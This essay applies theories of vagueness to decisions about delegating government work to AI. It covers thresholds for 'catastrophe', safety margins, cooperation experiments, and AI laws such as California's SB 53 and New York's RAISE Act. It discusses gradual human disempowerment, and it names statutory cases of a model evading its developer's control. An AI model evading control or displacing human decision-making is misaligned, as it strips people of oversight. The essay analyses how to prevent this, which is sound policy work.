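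The third pattern, a fixed switching point, is the familiar one. With the second machine, Alpha gives up a party worth 10 units for a 50% chance of the riches, so he should invest whenever the riches are worth more than 20 units. Williams would expect the same pattern from Alpha in the Cabinet if epistemicism were true, because whether Alpha is Omega would just be another fact Alpha didn't know.

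Degree theorists also have a fixed switching point, but for a different reason. If it is half true that Alpha is Omega, then Omega's gains matter to Alpha half as much as his own. Riches worth 20 units to Omega count as 10 for Alpha, the same as the party.

Williams's own account is supervaluational, but unlike Fine, he prefers to say that every claim is either true or false, and that in a borderline case it is indeterminate which. He argues for the fourth pattern by eliminating the other three. If Alpha always rejected, he would be treating Omega as somebody else, and if he always invested, he would be treating Omega as himself. Either would settle a question that is supposed to be unsettled. Williams thinks the best explanation of a fixed switching point requires degrees of truth, which conflict with the principle that every claim is either true or false.

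This argument assumes that a self-interested person should care about Omega only if he *is* Omega. Someone who thinks shared memories and plans are what matter could care about Omega to some extent without asking whether they are the same person. He would then have a fixed switching point without needing degrees of truth. Williams acknowledges that people could reject his premises. He also hopes to support the fourth pattern by showing that it fits how people respond to vague questions.

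### Caprice and Randomize

Two rules produce the fourth pattern. Under the first, which Williams takes from Weatherson and calls Caprice, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one precisification. Alpha may therefore invest or reject. But Caprice alone would also permit any pattern of choices, including a fixed switching point, so Williams adds a second rule, Randomize. Under Randomize, Alpha must choose at random, with the chance of each option equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best.

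Now suppose that a law requires the minister to provide each service in the cheapest way until a catastrophe has happened, and forbids her to hand over anything more to AI after that. AI is the cheapest way. At step 100, the law requires her to hand over the next service under 67% of the thresholds and forbids it under the other 33%. Under Caprice she may do either, while under Randomize she should hand it over with a probability of 67%.

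Williams defends such a choice in *Indeterminate Oughts*, though it sounds irresponsible. Anyone who criticised the minister for handing over the service would have to claim that a catastrophe had already happened. Whether it had is a question with no settled answer, so nobody who stays neutral on it can criticise her. Williams adds that the minister has reason to feel uneasy, because the way she reached her decision could easily have led to the opposite one. An unreliable way of deciding is still unreliable when it happens to produce a good decision.

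The minister should also avoid borderline options when she can, and use Randomize only when every option is borderline. Williams imagines that he has promised to bring a bowerbird something blue, and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Surely he should bring the spoon. Similarly, if the law forbade handing over services after a catastrophe but did not require handing them over before one, keeping the clerks would be clearly lawful at step 100, and the minister should keep them.

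Even in those cases, the rule is seriously flawed because it ignores how much is at stake. The chance of each option depends on how many precisifications make it best, not on how much better it is. Even if breaking the ban would do a thousand times as much harm as wasting money on clerks, Randomize gives the minister a 67% chance of handing over the service. An epistemicist with the same 0.33 would keep the clerks, because a one-in-three chance of the much larger harm outweighs a two-in-three chance of the smaller one.

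Randomize does better as an account of what people say. If we ask the minister whether step 101 is the onset, she will say "yes" with probability 0.9% and otherwise give a flat "no". People usually reject a proposed cutoff outright in this way, whereas an epistemicist should only say that step 101 is unlikely to be the onset. But a wrong answer to a question about a word does little harm, so success here is weak support for using the same rule to run a country.

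### Paying to delegate and paying to undo it

Resolving the same vagueness afresh each time can be expensive. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to refund half his money if he agrees to cancel Omega's riches. The refund would pay for a mediocre party worth 5 units.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refund | +5 | −95 |
| Refuse the refund | +100 | −100 |

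Accepting the refund is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice permits it. But if Alpha had rejected the original deal, he would have had +10 or −90. Investing and then accepting the refund leaves him 5 units worse off than if he had rejected the deal, whether or not he is Omega. If he makes each choice at random with even chances, this will happen in a quarter of cases.

Williams's remedy is to let earlier choices constrain later ones. When Alpha acts, he rules out the precisifications on which the action was a mistake, and from then on he considers only the rest. His first choice, to invest, was arbitrary. It was a mistake on the precisifications that make Omega someone else, so he rules these out. The refund is a bad deal on all those that remain, so he refuses it, and this choice is not arbitrary.

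A government could fall into the same trap. Suppose that at step 100 the minister can pay 10 million pounds for a contract that hands the tax office to AI. If no catastrophe has happened, the contract is lawful and worth 50 million to the country. If a catastrophe has happened, the contract is unlawful and does 50 million of harm. Before any work moves to AI, the supplier offers to cancel the contract for another 5 million. The table compares each option, in millions of pounds, with keeping the clerks from the start.

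| | No catastrophe has happened | A catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep the contract | +40 | −60 |
| Sign, then cancel | −15 | −15 |
| Never sign | 0 | 0 |

If the minister chooses afresh each time, she has a 67% chance of signing and then a 33% chance of cancelling. So about 22% of the time, the country pays 15 million pounds to end up where it began. Two ministers from different parties could produce the same result without either making a mistake that a neutral critic could identify.

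If the government follows Williams's remedy, signing the contract crosses off all the thresholds below 63.4%. On those that remain, no catastrophe has happened, so the government keeps the contract. It can still respond to new facts. If auditors discovered that the future had lost 95% of its value, that would be a catastrophe on every threshold, and the government could cancel the contract without inconsistency.

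The remedy prevents waste, but it doesn't determine where the government should stop. Each further handover rules out the lowest remaining thresholds. A government that hands over another service at step 150 is left with those above 77.9%, and one that has never refused by step 229 has only those just below 90%. A government that chose at random at every borderline step would have only a 30% chance of getting past step 150 without refusing. But under Caprice alone, a government that wanted to delegate could act on the 90% threshold from the beginning without being inconsistent.

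Chang has argued that conflicting values can lead to a similar loss. Suppose a government can choose cheaper services with less political influence for its citizens, or more expensive services with more influence, and there is no fact about which is better. It first chooses the more expensive services, even though the cheaper ones are offered with a small extra saving. Later it gives up the added influence for the cheaper services without the extra saving. Each choice was permissible by itself, but the government could have had the same cheaper services and the extra saving. It can avoid this loss, too, by letting its first choice commit it to a way of weighing the two values.

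### Being paid to wait

The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with Williams's rules. Suppose the broker offers Alpha one extra unit to make his decision five minutes later. He should obviously accept, because he can still do whatever he would have done now. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random when the time comes. On the precisifications that make him Omega, waiting is worth

$$\tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12(10)+1=56,$$

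which is less than the 100 he would get by investing now. On the others, waiting is worth −94, which is less than the −90 he would get by rejecting now. Waiting is therefore not best on any precisification, and Caprice forbids it.

Williams considers several replies. The simplest is that Alpha can decide now to wait and then invest, or to wait and then reject, and these plans are worth 101 and −89 respectively. But real people can't make a plan for every contingency. His most ambitious reply is that Alpha should assume he will act rationally. On the precisifications that make him Omega, investing later is rational, so Alpha should be certain that he will invest. On the others, he should be certain that he will reject. Waiting is then best on every precisification. The drawback is that Alpha must be certain, on every precisification, about a choice that he knows has a 50% chance of going either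 way.

The reply also doesn't help if the broker offers Alpha the extra unit for deciding by a coin toss. The outcomes and chances are the same as if Alpha waited and chose at random, but Williams's rules permit waiting and forbid the coin toss. Williams admits that this is puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong. One difference is that a person who chooses has taken a side, which guides later choices, while a person who tosses a coin has not, and so is not protected against the refund trap.

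### Half measures

Williams's rules also forbid compromise. In his example, a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and doctors can give an expensive and excellent treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If they were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on some precisifications and withholding treatment is best on the rest. The cheap treatment isn't best on any of them, so the doctors may not choose it.

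Half measures are a natural response to a gradual danger. Suppose the minister could keep all, half, or none of her clerks in reserve, and that a law makes the reserve's value depend on whether a catastrophe has happened.

| | No catastrophe has happened | A catastrophe has happened | Average, weighted by 0.67 and 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the clerks | −40 | +60 | −6.5 |
| Keep half | −10 | +45 | +8.4 |
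| Keep none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An epistemicist who treats 0.33 as a probability will keep half the clerks. Williams's rules require the minister to keep all of them or none, however the stakes compare, which makes the rules hard to accept as a guide to policy. The epistemicist's advice seems better, even to someone who doesn't believe in a hidden onset.

But epistemicists can't take the weighted average for granted. Williams thinks that uncertainty about facts should affect what a person ought to do, but uncertainty about what is valuable should not. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it has some vague feature and 0 if it doesn't, and someone thinks it is 50% likely to have the feature. If her uncertainty is about the facts, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and she should prefer an outcome certain to be worth 0.8. If it is about what is valuable, then on Williams's view the outcome is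 worth either 1 or 0, and she doesn't know which. He is inclined to count ignorance about the cutoffs of moral words as ignorance of fact, but he knows of no compelling argument either way.

### Belief as expected degree of truth

Degree theorists can hedge too. If the bowerbird values blue things, two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 count as 1.2 blue things, so the bird should prefer them to one that is completely blue. When every option is only borderline permissible, Williams suggests that a degree theorist should choose the one that is permissible to the highest degree. He thinks this is the most promising approach that gives up classical logic.

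This approach fits Smith's rule that confidence in a claim should match its expected degree of truth, which is the probability-weighted average of the degrees it might have. Suppose the minister thinks the country is equally likely to be at step 100 or step 150. The claim that a catastrophe has happened is true to degree 0.33 at step 100 and 0.70 at step 150, so she should be about 52% confident in it. This single number reflects both her uncertainty about the facts and the vagueness of "catastrophe".

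Keefe (2016) argues in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* that this account fails, and that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to provide a single detailed account of how strongly to believe things. The minister's case suggests one reason to doubt the account. Since she doesn't know where the country is, she should pay for a survey to find out. If she knew that it was at step 122, she would also be 52% confident, because at that step it is 52% true that a catastrophe has happened, but she would learn nothing from a survey. Her level of confidence therefore doesn't show whether research could answer her question.

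Smith's view also has the strange result that the minister should be 34% confident that step 101 is the onset, compared with the epistemicist's 0.9%. Step 101 is the onset if step 100 is safe and step 101 is catastrophic. These claims are true to degrees 0.67 and 0.34, so Smith's rule for "and" makes their combination true to degree 0.34. By the same reasoning, the minister should be about 50% confident that step 120 is the onset, although only one step can be. People find claims about such exact cutoffs wild and reject them, as Williams remarks about colours. A degree theorist can avoid these results by using Edgington's rule for "and", which lowers the figure for step 101 to 0.9%.

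Other philosophers think that belief in a borderline claim differs from ordinary uncertainty. Stephen Schiffer proposes a special kind of partial belief for such claims, which involves its own form of ambivalence. Williams says this idea inspired the weights in Randomize, but that Schiffer told him the account rules out choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* departs further from probability. In Field's model, our degree of belief in a claim equals the probability that it is *determinately* true. Suppose the minister, unsure how far the series has gone, thinks there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe has determinately happened, a 30% chance that it determinately hasn't, and a 50% chance that the case is borderline. She should then believe "a catastrophe has happened" to degree 0.2 and "no catastrophe has happened"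 to degree 0.3. The remaining 0.5 is the probability she gives to the case being borderline. She should still be certain that a catastrophe either has or hasn't happened, because Field keeps classical logic.

If the minister knows that the country is at step 100, and that step 100 is borderline, both of her degrees of belief should be 0. The share of thresholds makes no difference, so she can ignore the figure of 0.33. This captures well the thought that there is nothing to speculate about, but it doesn't help her decide what to do about the tax office. If she multiplied the payoffs by these degrees of belief, every option would come to zero, so she would need another rule to choose between them.

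## Setting limits on delegation when the onset has no clear location

A law could spare the minister from asking at every step whether a catastrophe has happened. It could stop delegation well before the earliest plausible onset, replace the word "catastrophe" with an exact number, or impose duties that grow as delegation grows. Stopping early fits best with epistemicism, the exact number with supervaluationism, and the growing duties with degree theories. None of these pairings is strict, and each design has practical weaknesses that no theory of vagueness can fix.

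### Stopping well short of the onset

An epistemicist thinks that there is an onset somewhere ahead and that nobody can find it. If crossing it matters, the obvious response is to stop early. In the 1% series, a legislature could forbid every step after step 50. The country would stop before the onset on every threshold from 50% to 90%. It would also stop in time if 45% turned out to be a reasonable threshold, since that puts the onset at step 60.

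The law has to specify step 50 or something measurable that corresponds to it. A rule such as "stop when you no longer know that you are safe" would fail because, on the epistemicist's account, people can lose this knowledge without noticing.

The theory doesn't determine how early to stop. By step 50 the future has already lost 39.5% of its value, so a country could stop before the word "catastrophe" applies and still lose a great deal. If the legislature knew the harms and benefits of every step, it could compare them directly and ignore the onset. A safety margin is more useful when the legislature doesn't know them, because stopping early also protects against measurement errors and undiscovered tipping points.

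OpenAI has used this kind of caution with its own models. Its safety rules define levels of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the next level up, for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on cyber uses.

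OpenAI could resolve its uncertainty by studying Astra, and it had an answer within a month. But an epistemicist expects no such answer about "catastrophe", so a margin around the onset would have to be permanent. Reaching the level also changed the safeguards but did not prevent the release. And OpenAI both wrote the levels and judged whether its model had reached them, which is a weak arrangement for a limit meant to restrain the company.

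### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

A safety margin is harder to maintain when several countries must do it jointly. Each gains from delegating a little more, and each can hope that the others will hold back. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a similar problem with 400 University of Magdeburg students in 40 groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten members. But if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

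Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For the other 20, a computerised spinning wheel picked a number between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. (In half the groups of each kind, the loss was also uncertain, at between €10 and €20, which made no significant difference.)

Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, while none of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold did. Sixteen of those 20 bought too few chips to have any chance. The other four had at best a one-in-five chance, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

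Members of groups with an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of about 167 chips, compared with about 150 in groups that knew the threshold. But the uncertain groups bought only about 79 chips, while the others bought about 153. More than three quarters of students facing an uncertain threshold bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

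When the threshold was uncertain, the group's best plan was to buy all 200 chips, which would have made the loss impossible. This is equivalent to stopping well short of the onset. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each further chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member. With the 5-cent payment added, each chip is worth 20 cents to each member and €2 to the whole group. But the buyer of an expensive chip pays €1 and gets back only 20 cents, so a selfish player leaves the buying to others.

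A narrower range makes each chip more valuable, because it removes a larger part of the danger. If the range of possible thresholds is $R$ chips wide, one more chip is worth $15/R+0.05$ euros to its buyer. This covers the cost of €1 only if

$$R\leq\frac{15}{1-0.05}\approx 15.8.$$

Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 10 chips and fail with a range of 20. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with 50 groups, ten for each range, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

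| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 range each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012 so closely that the two papers probably share those 20 groups. The evidence for a sharp change in behaviour therefore comes mainly from the 30 groups with ranges in between, but the difference between the 145–155 and 140–160 ranges is large.

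These results apply to tipping points more directly than to a vague onset. In the experiment, a real loss of €15 depends on whether the students reach the threshold. If the onset only marks where a word begins to apply, crossing it brings no sudden loss. Countries would then have even less reason to keep a safety margin than the students had to buy chips.

The experiments also leave out things governments can do. The students played for real stakes only once and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg think countries need ways to enforce cooperation when a threshold is uncertain. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. A treaty on delegation could similarly set its own limit and penalize parties that cross it. Everyone could know that limit even if the onset remained uncertain,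 and a large enough penalty would give the parties the same incentives as the groups that knew the threshold.

### Catastrophe by stipulation

On the supervaluationist view, a legislature that picks a number from the borderline range is settling a question that people's use of the word "catastrophe" leaves open, rather than guessing where the catastrophe begins. Two American states have set such numbers for AI, although for a different kind of catastrophe.

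California enacted a law on advanced AI models, SB 53, in September 2025. An unofficial copy in an online archive, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

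- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's online edition of the statute (2026). The bill that rewrote it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition almost word for word. An earlier text used the term "critical harm" and required 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq. The title of a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, indicates the reason for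 the new wording.

New York lowered its threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50, though no one had discovered anything new about how large a catastrophe must be. A supervaluationist can say that both numbers were acceptable and that the state had a good practical reason to prefer 50. An epistemicist can also accept the change, because the legislature was writing a law rather than trying to locate the true cutoff for "catastrophic", which might be at neither number.

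### Could such a definition cover slow disempowerment?

The definition does not fit the country with 200 institutions.

| What the definition requires | What happens in the delegation series |
|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage to property | People lose influence over decisions |
| A single incident | The loss comes in 1,000 steps |
| A weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model that evades control | Institutions hand over control willingly, and the AI systems do what the institutions ask |
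| Something other than lawful activity of the federal government | Ministries and the army delegate by lawful order |

The other requirements would still exclude nearly all of the 1,000 steps even if we treated them as one incident, just as we could treat 69 steps of the 1% series as one event. Even a blackout at step 900 that killed 60 people would probably not count if the AI system had simply misjudged the demand for power, because this is neither a crime on the list nor an evasion of control.

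A definition based on deaths or damage cannot cover slow disempowerment as such, because people can lose all their influence while they stay alive and prosperous. This would still be true if a legislature deleted "single incident", dropped the list and counted deaths over a whole century. And if people did start to die in large numbers at the end of the series, a law that first applied then would have done nothing to limit delegation. The California legislature did not make a drafting error, since it was concerned with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

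A stipulated limit that covered disempowerment would have to refer to people's ability to take decisions back from AI. For example, a law could require each of the 200 institutions to run without AI for 30 days every year. The 30-day figure would be as arbitrary as the figure of 50 deaths, but an institution at step 1,000 would fail the test, and so would many at earlier steps.

Sahoo proposes that constitutions should limit delegation and reserve some high-impact decisions for human deliberation. People would keep making these decisions even if AI could make better ones, because the ability to deliberate weakens when nobody uses it. He accepts that this would be slow and wasteful. Someone would still have to decide which decisions had a high impact, but a list of named decisions would be fairly easy to apply.

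### Who may choose the number?

If several thresholds fit a word's meaning equally well, expertise in that meaning is no basis for choosing one. A legislature's claim to choose is based on its authority to decide for the people affected.

The two American laws fix the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but leave large developers to define their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

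From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not among them. In New York, a new office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports from 2028, so it could propose a different death threshold.

Letting developers set the thresholds would be a poor way to limit delegation, even though they know their models best, because a company that profits from delegation has a reason to choose the highest acceptable threshold. On the supervaluationist view, critics couldn't accuse the company of getting the meaning of the vague term wrong, so they would have to object to its conflict of interest.

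A legislature may itself be one of the 200 institutions. By step 700, its members might vote on limits that AI systems drafted and recommended, and few members might be able to assess the alternatives. It is safer to choose the number while people still make the decisions. Sahoo similarly worries that by the time people most need procedures for contesting AI decisions, they may have lost the skills to use them.

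### Exact rules or vague standards?

A legislature could also forbid institutions to "delegate so much that people lose meaningful control" instead of forbidding a specific step, such as step 51. Courts would then decide what the phrase means.

Legal philosophers often discuss this choice using H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers skateboards. Scott Soames, whose argument Silk (2019) discusses in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, thinks this vagueness can be an advantage because it lets lawmakers leave hard cases to someone who will know more about them. A judge can allow skateboards if the council passed the rule to reduce pollution, or forbid them if it wanted to prevent collisions on crowded paths.

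Soames believes epistemicists can't explain this advantage. On their view, "vehicle" either applies to skateboards or doesn't, so the judge's first duty is to follow whichever answer is more likely to be right, regardless of what the council wanted. Silk replies that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, and the council's purpose may be part of that use. An epistemicist could then expect "vehicle" to have different cutoffs in the two parks. Silk concludes that theories of vagueness have fewer consequences for law than most writers have thought.

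Roy Sorensen doubts that vagueness has any function in law. He thinks many supposed examples of useful vagueness are examples of generality. "Vehicle" is useful because it covers lorries, motorcycles and vans in one word, and it would still cover them if it had no borderline cases. He also thinks that leaving a question to officials makes sense only if they are better placed to find the answer, and that nobody can find out whether a word applies to a borderline case. In his view, a judge who announces that a skateboard is a vehicle is being insincere.

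Sorensen's critics answer that an official can be better placed to decide what to do, even if she is no better placed to know whether a vague word applies. This seems right for delegation. A regulator at step 150 couldn't discover whether a catastrophe had happened, but she would know far more than today's legislators about what step 151 would do.

Leaving the decision to future officials is much riskier here than in the park, though, because courts and regulators also delegate to AI. If AI issues court rulings without review, a vague standard leaves AI systems to decide whether people have delegated too much to them. An exact limit on delegation by the courts would reduce this danger, even if vague standards governed everyone else.

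People can also obey an exact rule without serving its purpose. If the law requires a person to approve every ruling, an office can employ someone to approve rulings all day without reading them. A standard that required "meaningful" review would rule this out, but a court would then have to decide how much time per file was enough, with no clear line between, say, ten minutes and nine.

Some vagueness will remain in any case. Timothy Endicott gives the example of a rule against driving with bald tyres. A new tyre isn't bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so it seems that nobody can break the rule. A minimum tread depth would solve this problem, but Endicott (1997) argues in his doctoral thesis that lawmakers can't remove vagueness from law altogether, and that the resulting uncertainty is not trivial. His later book, *Vagueness in Law* (2000), adds that the resources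 judges rely on besides the law's wording are commonly vague too.

SB 53 illustrates his point. Its 50-person threshold is exact, but "foreseeable", "serious injury", "single incident" and "meaningful human oversight" are all vague. If an explosion kills 40 people and injures 20, whether it crosses the threshold depends on how many of the injuries are serious.

### Treating near-identical cases very differently

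Even an exact rule that everyone obeys can be unfair to people on either side of the line. In *Hell and Vagueness*, Sider (2002) argues on these grounds that a just God could not divide everyone between heaven and hell if the people in heaven were much better off than those in hell.

Sider's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality of justice, which rules out "very unequal treatment of persons who are very similar in relevant respects". A fair way to divide people between heaven and hell would depend on something like their good deeds or their faith. Good deeds come in degrees, and faith has borderline cases, such as a drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday. We can therefore imagine a line of people from the clearly faithful to the clearly faithless, with almost no difference between neighbours. If everyone goes to either heaven or hell, two neighbours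 in that line must have entirely different fates.

God could be generous and admit all the borderline cases to heaven. Sider answers that there is no sharp line between the borderline cases and the clearly faithless either, so the same injustice would occur further down. A safety margin has the same problem. Moving the limit from the middle of the borderline range to a point before it begins makes catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't make the difference between steps 50 and 51 any larger.

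An epistemicist might say that God knows the exact cutoff for "faith" and can use it. Sider replies that even if there is such a cutoff, it has no great moral importance. Suppose a man becomes bald by losing one hair in the shower. Even if someone told him so, he would have no more reason to regret losing that hair than the one he lost the morning before. This supports the argument that the minister should weigh the harm of the step itself, without adding a penalty for crossing the onset.

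Almeida (2008), in *On Vague Eschatology*, uses supervaluationism to defend the division. He argues that two people could be in nearly the same moral state with only one of them beyond redemption, and that perfect justice would then allow God to treat them very differently. But this requires being beyond redemption to have great moral importance even when it depends on a tiny difference, and Sider would deny that it does.

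Sider holds human institutions to a lower standard. A college has limited places and incomplete information about its applicants, so it sometimes has to draw an arbitrary line. A legislature that limits delegation has the same excuse, since it can't measure every institution precisely and officials need a rule they can apply.

The excuse for an arbitrary line is weaker when a legislature could easily soften its effect. Suppose a law closes any institution that leaves more than 70% of its decisions to AI, so a port authority at 70.1% shuts down while a water company at 69.9% stays open. If the law only required the port authority to file an extra report, it would treat the two much more equally, and the arbitrary number would be easier to accept. Many of the consequences of meeting the definitions in California and New York are similarly mild. When a developer's model causes a harm that meets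 the definition, California requires the developer to report it within 15 days of discovering it, and New York generally requires a report within 72 hours.

### Duties that grow with delegation

A legislature can avoid large jumps by making duties increase gradually. This suits degree theorists, who believe that small differences between cases should make only small differences to what is true of them.

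Such duties could depend on Anthropic's measure of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. No law seems to tie duties to this figure, but one could. For example, outside inspectors might check one in every thousand AI-led tasks for each percentage point of research that AI leads. They would have checked at most one task in a thousand in February and 26 in a thousand in August, and they would check 27 in a thousand if the share rose to 27%. A company just above any given figure would therefore have almost the same duties as one just below it.

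Growing duties can also support cooperation without a known threshold. Suppose that in the experiments each player had to pay a charge of 96 cents for every chip she failed to buy. An expensive chip costs €1, but buying it would save her the charge and bring her at least 5 cents, so she would gain whatever the others did. All the groups would then buy 200 chips, even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A charge of 50 cents would be too low, because a selfish player would still refuse to buy expensive chips when the range was that wide.

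The main weakness of Anthropic's figure is that it measures delegation, not disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which AI takes over important decisions, people lose influence, and the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and they stress that each stage needs its own evidence. Anthropic's figure is evidence about the first stage, in one company. A laboratory where AI leads 60% of the research but people could take over within a week might have lost less control than one where AI leads 20% and nobody understands the results. Duties could instead depend on how long an institution would take to resume work without AI, though this would be harder to measure.

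The figure is also self-reported. A company that had to pay for more inspections as its share rose would have a reason to divide tasks into smaller pieces, or to record a little extra guidance as a larger human contribution. Outside auditors would need access to the underlying records to prevent this.

Degree theories do not supply the schedule of duties either. If duties were proportional to how true it is that a catastrophe has happened, there would be none in the 1% series before step 69, when the steps do the most damage, and they would stop growing after step 230, although the losses continue. It would be better to base the schedule on the amount of delegation or loss, which supporters of any theory could accept.

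Gradual duties also never require anyone to stop. A wealthy company could accept every inspection and continue to full delegation. If there is a tipping point on the way, duties that rise slowly may still be light when the company reaches it. When AI costs 120 pounds a ruling, the benefits office slides towards full delegation once it has handed over more than 20% of its rulings, so serious duties that begin only above 50% would come too late.

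A legislature can deal with this by combining the designs. It could impose duties early, increase them as delegation grows, and ban delegation beyond an exact limit. If the duties are already heavy just below the limit, crossing it makes less difference than it would under a simple ban, which partly answers Sider's objection. The limit also gives countries something definite to agree on.

### What a stipulated limit settles

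All three theories allow a treaty to set such a limit. If the parties choose a loss of 70%, a country breaks the treaty if it takes step 120 of the 1% series. At step 121, the country's lawyers could argue that it has done nothing wrong, because no catastrophe has happened.

An epistemicist would say the lawyers might be right about the catastrophe, although nobody can know. A supervaluationist would say there is no settled answer, and a degree theorist would say the lawyers' claim is about half true. But all three would agree that the country has broken the treaty, because the treaty refers to a loss of 70% and not to the true onset.

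None of them would accept that setting the treaty's limit at step 120 makes the catastrophe begin there. The treaty could use the phrase "catastrophe, for the purposes of this agreement" to prevent confusion. This wording would also meet Sorensen's charge of insincerity, since an official who applied the definition would not be claiming to know when a catastrophe in the ordinary sense begins. For the same reason, a government at step 119 can say that it has kept the treaty, but it can't cite this as proof that no catastrophe has happened.

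The theories do differ over whether the parties could have put the limit in the wrong place. If the true onset is step 90, an epistemicist would say that the parties had set the limit of a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe 30 steps too late. For a supervaluationist, a limit at 70% can't be misplaced, because 70% is an acceptable threshold. It could still be unwise, for instance if a tipping point came at step 80.

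They also agree that the parties may move the limit, which could let a government raise it in small steps. A government at step 119 can point out that a limit of 75% fits the word just as well as 70%, and that the difference is small. If the limit starts at 50% and the government wins an increase of five percentage points each time it approaches the limit, it needs only eight amendments to reach 90%. The parties could guard against this by requiring a large majority for any increase, as Sahoo suggests for the budgets of institutions that work on prevention. They could also require every proposal to state the total loss since step 0, not just the difference from the current limit.
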